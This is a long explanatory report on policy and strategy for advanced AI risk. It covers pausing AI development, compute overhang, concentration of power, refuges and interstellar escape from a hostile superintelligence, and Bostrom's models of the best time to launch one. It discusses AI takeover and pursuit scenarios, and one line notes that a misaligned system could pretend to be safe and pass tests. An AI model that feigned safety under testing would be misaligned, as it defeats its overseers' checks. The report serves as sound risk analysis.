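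The risk of theft is also central to Christiano's case for pausing algorithmic progress early. Patel (2026) explains in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, that if China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of rapid self-improvement, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Slowing down while models are weaker would preserve the option of stopping later. Christiano's third Hinton Lecture is about the steps this would take, from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination.

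### A sudden jump afterwards

A pause could make the next advance more abrupt. Suppose developers stop training larger models for five years, but the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and methods become three times as efficient each year. There would then be 32 times as many chips, and a given result would take 1/243 as much compute. The first developer to restart could make a jump equivalent to using almost 7,800 times as much compute (author's arithmetic). Carlsmith worries that such an overhang of unused capacity could harm a civilisation that had not had time to adapt.

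Restricting research would remove most of this jump, since better methods account for the larger factor in the example. MIRI's draft would also let the coalition limit the number of new AI chips made each year and, when it was ready, raise the compute thresholds in steps. These measures would help if the halt ended as planned, but if the treaty collapsed suddenly, nobody would enforce the steps, and countries might race with whatever chips they had.

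Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which countries would scrap their AI chips and the factories that make them. Any country that then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI, and because they expect tracking to work.

Another way to avoid the jump is to slow development without stopping it. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* favours a legal slowdown that begins as soon as possible and lasts until someone develops superintelligence, so that nobody has to judge when to end it. This avoids a sudden restart, but superintelligence would still arrive whether or not anyone had learned to align it.

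### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, for instance, American and Chinese inspectors would decide who could train a medium-sized model, and governments would track certain scientists. A government could use the same powers to spy on opponents or favour a friendly company.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, and they could then have more power than anyone in history. To limit the abuse of treaty powers, Scher and colleagues propose defining the powers narrowly, using them transparently and involving several countries.

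This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the race will leave power widely spread, but the controls could still outlast their purpose. They might also have to expand, because inspectors would need to watch ever smaller computers as compute requirements fell.

The AI Futures Project notes that a limit based on judgements of risk could let officials punish a company they disliked, while a fixed limit on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally. However, the fixed limit is cruder, and most of the extra time it gained would come early, when models are relatively weak and the time is less useful.

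### What people would give up

Delay could also mean that people die whom AI would have saved. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the pace, even a short pause could lead to many deaths.

Rodriguez replies that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the existing ones, which she thinks could still transform science and medicine. MIRI's draft keeps existing models in use and encourages specialised research, including on new drugs.

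A great deal could also change during a slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Economic growth still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

These replies don't cover benefits that only a much more capable AI could provide. A patient whose cure depended on superintelligence would have to wait for it, and might die in the meantime.

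Carlsmith acknowledges such costs and thinks they could sometimes outweigh the case for restraint, even while serious risk remains. But he argues that people who reject restraint in every case have no plan for a world in which humanity could survive only by slowing down. He would now build the means to slow AI, then decide how far to use them as the evidence improves. He also disagrees with campaigners who would largely give up technical safety research to work on restraint, because the purpose of slowing down is to allow more time for that research.

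## Getting out of reach: refuges, other planets, other stars

If people could neither prevent nor stop a hostile superintelligence, some might try to escape it by hiding on Earth, settling another planet or leaving for another star. Distance gives the most protection against a superintelligence that can't travel, has no interest in following, or moves no faster than the people it is chasing.

### Refuges on Earth

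People usually design refuges for disasters that end, so that the survivors can come out and rebuild. A bunker protects its occupants from blast, fallout or infection for as long as the food, fuel and air filters last. A remote island that grows its own food can close its ports during a pandemic and reopen them afterwards. A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, so it can stay submerged until the food runs out, usually after a few months.

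*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, agrees that large refuges, food stockpiles, and banks of data and DNA could help humanity last longer on Earth. But it argues that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several, and that many of these measures would work better in space.

Unlike fallout, a hostile AI that kept running would not fade with time, and it could search for survivors. It could find a bunker from its heat or from records of purchases and building plans. Islands are already mapped, and submarines have to return for food.

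Building more refuges brings diminishing returns. Suppose the AI finds any given refuge at a constant rate of 5% a year. A single refuge then lasts 20 years on average. If people build a hundred and the AI has to find each one separately, the last survives for about 104 years on average, only about five times as long (author's arithmetic). The gain is smaller if the AI finds a list of the others in the first refuge it opens.

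A refuge would be much more useful if the AI broke down. As the section on dependence explained, an AI that destroyed human industry too early would lose its power supply, or run out of working chips some years later. People with enough food to outlast it could then come out and rebuild. But an AI with a solar farm and spare parts might keep going for twenty years, longer than most stockpiles would last, so the refuge would have to grow food.

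An AI with no interest in people might also leave a refuge alone. This would protect the occupants only while the AI's other activities left them somewhere to live. If it covered the farmland with solar panels, for example, the occupants would be unable to feed themselves once their supplies ran out.

### A second home on Mars

Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, reportedly told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that Mars would give people somewhere to go if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis reportedly replied that the AI would follow them.

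Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, takes a position closer to Musk's. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, argues that a civilisation on several planets would be less likely to lose everything at once. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from what went wrong. The civilisation could also test advanced AI at remote outposts without putting everyone at risk.

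But he thinks AI is developing much faster than space travel. Some people predict superintelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or even centuries. AI is mainly a problem of computing and information, whereas space travel requires a lot of energy, as well as materials that can survive harsh conditions. Nobody has solved its medical problems or worked out how to govern distant settlements.

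Moving enough people would be slow even with good rockets. Musk has spoken of a city of a million people on Mars. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey about every 26 months. If 500 ships carrying 100 people each left every time, moving a million people would take 20 launch windows, or about 43 years (author's arithmetic). The settlers would also have to make everything they needed, including air, medicines and computer chips. Until they could, the loss of Earth's industry would eventually kill them too, even if the AI never left Earth.

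Garrett uses this difference in speed to explain why astronomers have found no signs of alien civilisations. He suggests that AI usually destroys civilisations before they settle other planets, which would make it a "great filter", a barrier that few or none of them get past. His estimate uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that go on to have planets, life and technology, and then by the time L for which a civilisation sends out detectable signals. With optimistic values for the other factors, the number of such civilisations in the galaxy at any time is

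N ≈ 0.01 × L.

If L is 100 to 200 years, N is one or two, so it isn't surprising that searches have found nothing. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett gives a lifetime of less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when people could first send and receive signals between the stars, to about 2040, when he expects superintelligence.

Our failure to detect other civilisations is weak evidence for this. Garrett acknowledges that biologists put some of the factors many orders of magnitude lower than his optimistic values, in which case the galaxy would be quiet whatever AI did. An AI that destroyed its makers could also spread through space, and Garrett says an AI civilisation would be especially well suited to doing so. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached our galaxy from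 more than 2.5 million others. If hostile superintelligences were common and outlived their makers, at least one should probably have arrived by now.

Garrett's explanation works better if the disaster also destroys the AI, for instance in a nuclear war started by automated weapons. A settlement on Mars would be a good defence against such a disaster, because nothing would be left on Earth to attack it.

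A second planet adds much less protection against an AI that survives. Suppose people live on four planets, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction. They then have a one in 10,000 chance of losing all four. Now suppose the 10% applies only to Earth, and an AI strong enough to win there has a 90% chance of winning on each of the other three. The chance of losing all four is then about 7%, hardly better than the 10% for Earth alone (author's arithmetic).

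### Whether distance favours the defenders

An AI could reach Mars by radio if someone there received it and ran it. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, and a link carrying 200 megabits per second could send a one-terabyte model in about 11 hours. Settlers who relied on software updates from Earth might run the AI without knowing what they had installed.

Settlers could cut off contact to prevent this, and some groups might want to, especially if they had left to protect themselves from AI. Without a receiver, they couldn't pick up a computer virus from Earth or hear an AI's arguments. But they would also give up news, medical research and help in an emergency, and one bored or desperate person with an aerial could end the isolation.

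A spacecraft could still reach a settlement that had cut off contact. The New Horizons probe reached Pluto in less than ten years with technology from the early 2000s, so no settlement in the solar system would be more than a few years from a capable attacker. Settlers would also be easier to kill than people on Earth, because a hole in a sealed habitat lets out the air.

Defenders might do better in a war between star systems. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* responds to Torres's prediction that settlers would split into many species and cultures and fight one another. It argues that defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude over an attacker from another star. The attacker would have to send its forces across an enormous distance, with long delays and severe supply problems. The defenders would know their own system, have its resources nearby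 and be able to gather their forces in one place.

Defenders could also make conquest not worth the effort by destroying everything the attacker wanted except the star itself. With billions of undefended stars available, an attacker looking for resources would have little reason to choose a defended one.

The paper makes an exception for a "huge technological imbalance", which it considers possible between humans and aliens but very unlikely between two human groups. A superintelligence pursuing people would fall within that exception. It might reach the system with a small machine that built factories from asteroids, and would then have local supplies like the defenders. Destroying the system's resources would also not deter an AI that wanted to get rid of possible rivals, since the defenders would be achieving that aim for it.

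Distance could still give settlers a long time, because an AI that mainly wanted matter and energy would probably use the empty star systems nearby first. That time would end when the AI ran out of easier places to go.

### A chase between the stars

The arithmetic of a chase shows how long a head start would last. Suppose the fugitives leave Earth at a constant speed v, and a faster pursuer leaves H years later at speed w, with both speeds as fractions of the speed of light. After t years the fugitives have travelled v × t light years and the pursuer w × (t − H). The pursuer catches them when the two distances are equal, which happens

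t = wH / (w − v)

years after the fugitives leave. The table shows the result for a head start of 100 years (author's arithmetic, using time as measured on Earth and ignoring the time needed to speed up).

| Fugitives' speed | Pursuer's speed | Years until capture | Distance from Earth (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 111 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 225 | 112.5 |
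| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1,100 | 990 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 9,900 | 9,702 |

A slow ship gains little beyond its head start. If it leaves a century early at a tenth of the speed of light, a pursuer travelling at half the speed of light catches it 125 years after it departs. A ship nearly as fast as its pursuer stays ahead far longer, because the gap closes slowly. With the same head start, a ship at 0.9 of the speed of light would be caught by a pursuer at 0.99 after 1,100 years. Time also passes more slowly on a fast ship, so the people aboard would experience those 1,100 years as about 480.

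Fugitives would presumably want to stop somewhere. If their destination is D light years away, they arrive after D/v years and the pursuer arrives after H + D/w. The time they have there before the pursuer comes is

H − D × (1/v − 1/w).

If the ship travels at 0.1 times the speed of light and settles ten light years away, it arrives in year 100. A pursuer that leaves Earth that year at 0.5 times the speed of light arrives in year 120, so the settlers have 20 years to build defences. If they stopped at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun, about 4.2 light years away, they would have about 66 years. Each extra light year adds two years to the pursuer's journey but ten to the settlers', so going further leaves them less time.

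The settlers might get little warning. Light from the pursuer's launch would reach their settlement, ten light years away, in year 110. A pursuer travelling at half the speed of light would arrive ten years after that light, but one travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about 37 days after it (author's arithmetic).

### Where even light cannot follow

The formula leaves out the expansion of space, which is speeding up under the standard model of cosmology. Galaxies that are far enough apart will eventually separate too quickly for anything to cross the gap, even at the speed of light, so fugitives could in principle escape for good.

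Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. Its radius shrinks by about one light year each year, measured in today's distances, and on average about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable. A ship travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light could reach the same fraction of this radius.

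These figures give a condition for permanent escape. Let R be 16.5 billion light years. Fugitives who leave now at speed v can reach galaxies up to v × R away. A pursuer that leaves H years later at speed w can reach only w × (R − H), as long as H is small compared with R. The fugitives can therefore get somewhere the pursuer never can if

v / w > 1 − H / R.

With a head start of 100 years, H/R is about 6 parts in a billion. If the pursuer travelled at 0.99 of the speed of light, the fugitives could be at most about 1.8 metres per second slower, a brisk walking pace. With a head start of a million years, they could be about 18 kilometres per second slower (author's arithmetic).

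Even a fleet as fast as its pursuer would have few places to go. In a century, about 300 galaxies leave the region that light can still reach. The fleet would have to aim for one of these, and the journey would take more than 300 billion years (author's arithmetic from Ord's figures), compared with the universe's current age of 13.8 billion years. The pursuer wouldn't catch the fleet on the way, but the people on board would have to survive that long.

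The expansion of the universe will also create a barrier that people would not have to race to reach. According to Ord, our own small group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others in about 150 billion years, and other groups will be isolated at a similar time. People living in a different group from the AI would then be permanently safe from it, but they would first have to avoid it for about ten times the present age of the universe.

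Ord warns that the standard cosmological model isn't settled. If the expansion of space stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how far a ship could travel. A faster pursuer could then eventually reach the fugitives anywhere, though over such distances the chase would take longer than the formula gives, because space would still be expanding.

Armstrong and Sandberg discuss this kind of escape for criminals or oppressed groups fleeing a dominant civilisation. Such a group could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that nobody could catch it after working out which way it had gone. This seems possible when both sides have the same technology, but people fleeing a superintelligence would probably be slower than their pursuer.

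### What it would take to keep up

A machine can be far lighter than a ship full of people, so it takes much less energy to accelerate. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a machine that could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself, and they think it might weigh only 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design. A ship with human couples, life support and a factory could do the same job, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes.

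Slowing down at the destination increases the difference, because the rocket has to carry its own fuel. With nuclear fission, stopping a 30-gram machine from half the speed of light would take a probe of about 31 tonnes, about a million times the machine's weight.

If people sent a 5,000-tonne ship at a tenth of the speed of light and used nuclear fusion to stop it, the ship would weigh about 16,000 tonnes with fuel at departure, by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. If the launch system wasted half its energy, the launch would take as much energy as humanity uses in 39 years, at Ord's figure of 12 trillion watts. The fission probe, at half the speed of light, would need less than three years' worth. The pursuing probe would therefore travel five times as fast using about a fifteenth of the energy (author's arithmetic).

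A ship that could stay close to such a pursuer would need far more energy. To travel at 0.99 of the speed of light and stop with antimatter, the 5,000-tonne ship would have to weigh over 500,000 tonnes at departure. Launching it would take about 1.5 million years of humanity's present energy use, not counting the energy needed to make the antimatter (author's arithmetic).

Energy on that scale would have to come directly from the sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose dismantling the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of mirrors and collectors orbiting the sun. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use the power to mine material, launch it into orbit and build more collectors, which would power further mining. If processing a batch of material took five years, the whole planet would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.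 The swarm could then launch the 500,000-tonne ship with less than five seconds' output (author's arithmetic).

But the plan assumes that machines can do all of this without human workers. A civilisation able to dismantle Mercury would probably already have the kind of AI that the fugitives were trying to escape, and a hostile AI could use the same method. If it launched a probe after them as soon as its swarm was complete, people who had left when construction began would have a head start of about 31 years. If they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and the probe at half, it would catch them about 39 years after they left, before they reached the nearest star. The AI could launch sooner, because it wouldn't need the whole swarm to send one probe.

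Dust is another danger, because at 0.99 of the speed of light a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would fold each probe until its front measured one square centimetre, and send 40 probes to each galaxy so that at least one arrived. On the longest of those journeys, a single probe would meet three or four dangerous grains. A crewed ship with a front of 100 square metres would meet more than three million (author's arithmetic), so it would need very good shielding.

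Ord also thinks such journeys would be particularly hard for biological travellers. A ship would have to keep working for millions of years between groups of galaxies, and the expansion of space would slow it down unless it accelerated again.

People could avoid much of the weight if they could travel as data. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one gram of diamond, with its atoms used as bits, could in theory store the contents of every brain in Britain. If people could run human minds on computers, their ships might be as light and fast as the machines chasing them. Nobody can copy a brain this way, and people might need a superintelligence's help to learn how. They would then have to trust it with the copied minds.

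### Whether anything would follow

An AI that didn't fear the fugitives or need their resources might let them go. Governments leave alone many isolated communities that they could easily reach, but they do so mostly by choice, and an AI might not show the same restraint.

An AI might pursue people for even a minor reason if doing so took few of its resources. With about 41 days of a complete Dyson swarm's energy output, it could launch a fusion-powered probe at 0.8 of the speed of light towards every star in the Milky Way (author's arithmetic from Armstrong and Sandberg's figures), so it wouldn't have to know where the fugitives had gone. Sending 30-gram machines to every galaxy within reach would take between about 24 minutes and six hours of the swarm's output, depending on the rocket. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes, it would take between 754 and 11,400 years of output.

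An AI could have several reasons to follow people who flee. It might want more matter and energy, in which case it would spread whether or not anyone had fled. It might also worry about the fugitives. A few hundred people pose no threat to a superintelligence on their own, but in a few centuries they could build another one with different aims.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation worried about escape could send "police probes" ahead of any fugitives. The probes could wait quietly and act only if somebody tried to build something forbidden. The same reasoning applies to rivals that may not exist yet. A civilisation content to leave the universe empty might still get there first, for fear that another would use it against them.

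Fugitives could send many ships in different directions and hope that the pursuer missed one. This might work, but only if the pursuer couldn't visit every star. Hiding would also be difficult, because a large ship has to burn thousands of tonnes of fuel to stop, and the settlers would then give off heat for as long as they lived there. A small probe in a distant galaxy would be much harder to notice.

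An indifferent AI could harm people without pursuing them. A Dyson swarm that captured all the sun's light would leave Earth frozen and dark. Letting Earth keep its sunlight would mean giving up only about one two-billionth of the sun's output (author's arithmetic from Ord's figures). An AI with even a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore leave a gap in the swarm, but one with no such preference would have no reason to.

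If an AI used up the solar system, people on Mars would be no safer than people in a bunker on Earth. People travelling to another star would be safer until the AI's machines reached that star too. The main advantage of interstellar flight over a refuge is therefore protection from an AI that uses up the solar system but expands slowly or stops there. If the AI breaks down, a well-stocked refuge could save people at a tiny fraction of the cost.

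### What the fugitives would build

Leaving Earth wouldn't remove the reasons people had for building AI. A small crew on a ship would have to keep thousands of machines working for decades, and settlers on a hostile planet would have far too few people for the work. Both would want the most capable AI they could get. Garrett himself expects AI to be a key tool for making settlement of other planets possible.

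Distance would also make any ban hard to enforce. Inspectors on Earth can visit a data centre within a day, but a message to a settlement ten light years away would take ten years to arrive, and the reply would take another ten. Ord points out that the values of distant settlements could drift from those of the civilisation that founded them. Even if the first settlers all fled from AI and raised their children to fear it, their descendants a thousand years later might regard the danger as a legend.

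More settlements could therefore increase the risk to everyone, if a hostile superintelligence built in one settlement could reach the others. If each of ten settlements had a 0.1% chance per year of building one, the chance that at least one would do so within a century would be about 63%, compared with about 10% for a single settlement (author's arithmetic).

If a superintelligence built in one settlement couldn't reach the others, spreading out would make humanity more likely to survive. The chance that all ten settlements built one within a century would be less than one in a billion. Over much longer periods each settlement would probably fail, so survival would depend on people founding new settlements faster than they lost old ones.

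Suppose each settlement lasts 1,000 years on average and founds another every 500 years on average. A population that starts with one settlement then has a 50% chance of never dying out, and one that starts with ten has a 99.9% chance (author's arithmetic). This would count as lasting safety, although the growth couldn't go on forever because only about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

This example assumes that each disaster stays where it begins. But an AI that destroyed a settlement around one star could travel to settlements around neighbouring stars. If two fleets left Earth today in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, cosmic expansion would put them permanently out of each other's reach after about seven billion years (author's arithmetic). Until then, an AI that one fleet built could still reach the other.

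## How long a wait is worth

Even if humans succeed in holding back superintelligence, people who might have benefited from a safe system will die during the wait, and some other disaster could destroy humanity before the system arrives. Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the system safer by enough to outweigh these deaths and the added risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses a series of models to estimate the best length of the wait and finds that it is usually short.

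Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have a dangerous operation that would cure it. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, but the patient runs a small risk of dying every day of the wait. He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

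In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later. He leaves that analysis for future work, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He adds that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

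### The 97% threshold

The first model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

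(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. It depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Here x is the chance of human extinction, not the chance of losing control. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still, plausibly as high as 100%. Because the model is based on years of life, centuries lived under an AI that nobody could control would count as a gain. Lasting safety, meaning that humans never lose control, is a stricter standard.

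### Letting the risk fall

In the second model, people can choose when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. The table gives a selection of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, calculated for this report from Bostrom's formula, shows the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

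| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Launch once risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never | 97% |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

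An early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the risk falls by 90% a year, researchers finish most of the work in under two years. If it falls by only 1% a year, people die faster than the system becomes safer, so waiting reduces the chance that any given person lives to see a successful launch. The best wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. Without any progress, waiting only postpones the same risk, and the choice is again between launching at once and never launching.

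If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with average prospects has a 50% chance of surviving an immediate launch. If the launch comes after 9.4 years, they have a 79% chance of being alive for it and, if they are, an 81% chance of surviving it, or 64% overall. After 40 years the launch would be more than 99% safe, but they would have only a 37% chance of living to see it (author's arithmetic).

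The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of a short wait. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the number implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The actual rate is about 0.75%, and using it in the formula lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 (author's arithmetic). Twenty years is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is between those two figures.

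### Discounting and the quality of life

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18 (author's arithmetic). Success is then worth less than twice as much as staying put, instead of 35 times as much, so people who discount the future this way should accept less risk to achieve it.

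Discounting lengthens the best wait much more when safety research moves slowly. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, it extends the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years, and if the risk doesn't fall at all, to never launching.

Discounting has less effect if superintelligence would also improve life. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, then with the same 3% discount rate, the wait in the 10% case drops to 6.7 years, and in the 1% case people should again launch at once. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, any risk above about 34% is worth reducing first, however good life would be afterwards (author's arithmetic), because a better future also makes failure a greater loss.

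Bostrom also accounts for people's caution. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests they value the first extra decades more than later ones. Using a typical estimate of this preference from health economics, he finds that the wait lengthens from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The launch would then carry a risk of about 21%.

### A pause just before launch

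The model so far has the risk falling at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety progress would speed up once the system existed, because researchers could test it and use it in their work. He calls this a safety windfall. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

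The best pause is then 3.6 months for a system that starts with a 5% risk, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends when it does because progress then slows. The first 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half, but the next five years cut what remains by less than a quarter (author's arithmetic).

If developers can also choose how soon the system exists, it is often best to hurry and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is ten years away, the risk is 50%, and safety research will reduce it by only 5% a year until the system arrives. The best plan in the model is to build the system immediately, if possible, and launch it 1.3 years later, with a 26% risk of extinction. If developers took ten years to build it and then paused for 1.3 years, the risk would be 16% (author's arithmetic). In this case,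 the argument for hurrying rests on the deaths avoided and on impatience, and hurrying makes humanity as a whole less likely to survive.

The rates of progress are assumptions. Amodei gives the general idea some support by making a similar argument for slowing down now rather than in 2023. But a late pause is hard to carry out, because the developer has to keep a finished superintelligence confined and safe from thieves while researchers study it, and also has to stay ahead of competitors. Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also says that current leads are a few months, much shorter than 1.3 years. Two equally advanced countries might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data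 centres are idle.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If weapons made with near-superintelligent AI doubled that rate, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months. A treatment for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would lengthen the best pause. If the treatment cut the death rate to the level that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, and people discounted the future at 1.5% a year, the best pause for a 50% risk would be about 15 years.

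Developers could use tests to decide when to stop waiting. Bostrom adds a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail 95% of the time. In his eight scenarios, testing lengthens or shortens the average wait by up to about two years and changes the average risk at launch by less than four percentage points.

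Even these modest gains depend on dangerous systems usually failing the test. The model starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, which average 50%, and a single pass would lower that average to about 20% (author's arithmetic). If a misaligned system could pretend to be safe, as in the section on confinement, developers would learn almost nothing from a pass.

### A rule for the best moment

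A simpler calculation shows what drives these results. Let P0 be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m the background hazard, meaning the chance per year that something else prevents success. A launch after T years succeeds with probability

S(T) = exp(−mT) × (1 − P0 × exp(−rT)).

The first factor is the chance of getting to the launch, and the second is the chance that it goes well. Waiting longer lowers the first and raises the second. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives the best moment, when

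P0 × exp(−rT) = m / (r + m).

The left side is the risk that remains at launch. If it is already below m / (r + m) today, people should launch at once. Otherwise the best wait is

T = ln(P0 × (r + m) / m) / r.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and r is 20% a year. For a person with 40 years left to live, m is 2.5% a year, so they should want to launch after about 7.5 years, when the risk has fallen to 11%. If m is instead humanity's chance of dying out from another cause, say 0.1% a year, humanity should wait about 23 years, until the launch risk is 0.5%. These figures and the table are the author's arithmetic.

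| Time of launch | Average person lives to see it succeed | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 50% |
| After 7.5 years | 74% | 88% |
| After 23 years | 56% | 97% |

The two dates use the same facts about AI. They differ only because individuals die much more often than species do.

The gap between the best wait for the average person and the best wait for humanity widens when safety work is slow. If r, the rate of safety progress, is 1% a year instead of 20%, the average person does best with an immediate launch, despite the 50% risk. Humanity does best to wait about 170 years, which raises its chance of survival from 50% to 77% (author's arithmetic).

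Damon Binder published a more general condition in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If a launch has an 80% chance of going well and another year would raise that to 84%, the proportional gain is 5%, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the hazard is below about 5% a year. The condition applies even if the risk doesn't fall at a steady rate. If the risk does fall at a steady rate r, the condition becomes r × P / (1 − P) = m, where P is the remaining risk and m is the background hazard, which again gives P = m / (r + m).

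The rule assumes that a successful launch ends the danger. If later systems could still go wrong, or if the first one had to stay under control for centuries, success would be worth less and the hazard would continue after T.

It also shows why people might disagree even if they had the same evidence. With r at 20%, someone with ten years to live would want to launch after two years, at a risk of 33%, while someone with 60 years left would wait more than nine (author's arithmetic). Bostrom makes a similar point about the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose or less time to wait. Moral theories that give extra weight to the worst off therefore tend to favor an earlier launch. A political leader near the end of life would have a personal reason to accept far more risk than would be best for humanity.

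### Counting people not yet born

In 2003 Bostrom considered delay from the impersonal view. By his own summary, he showed that even very long delays in technology could in theory be best if they lowered existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's future. The arguments are compatible because the 2003 one gives weight to everyone who might ever live.

On that view, the loss from delay can look small, given Ord's figures from the previous section. About three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach become unreachable each year, so losing 1% of them would take about 67 million years. Someone who valued the future by the number of galaxies people could settle would accept a delay of that length to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point (author's arithmetic).

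On the impersonal view, waiting millions of years could be worthwhile only if nothing else threatened humanity in the meantime. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk. The best wait depends on these other dangers and on the speed of safety research, and it may be decades rather than millions of years. If safety research reduces the launch risk at a rate r of 20% a year, even a background hazard of one in a million a year gives a best wait of only about 58 years, because the launch is almost perfectly safe by then.

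### Objections to the person-affecting view

Many readers objected to leaving out future generations. One commenter pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting life-years leaves out these wishes. Others called indifference to human extinction sociopathic.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his overall position, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Countries plan, for example, to keep nuclear waste sealed for centuries.

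One commenter tested how much concern for later generations matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, this extends the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6% (author's arithmetic). So a modest concern for the future doubles the wait in this case, and most people probably have at least that much.

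Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so by the first model's standard this would be an improvement. The commenter who raised this objection thinks almost everyone would find that outcome horrible. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone is arguably worse than certainly killing 97% of people, because the 3% who survived could have descendants.

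Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models account for the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. He also sees a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance. He notes that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

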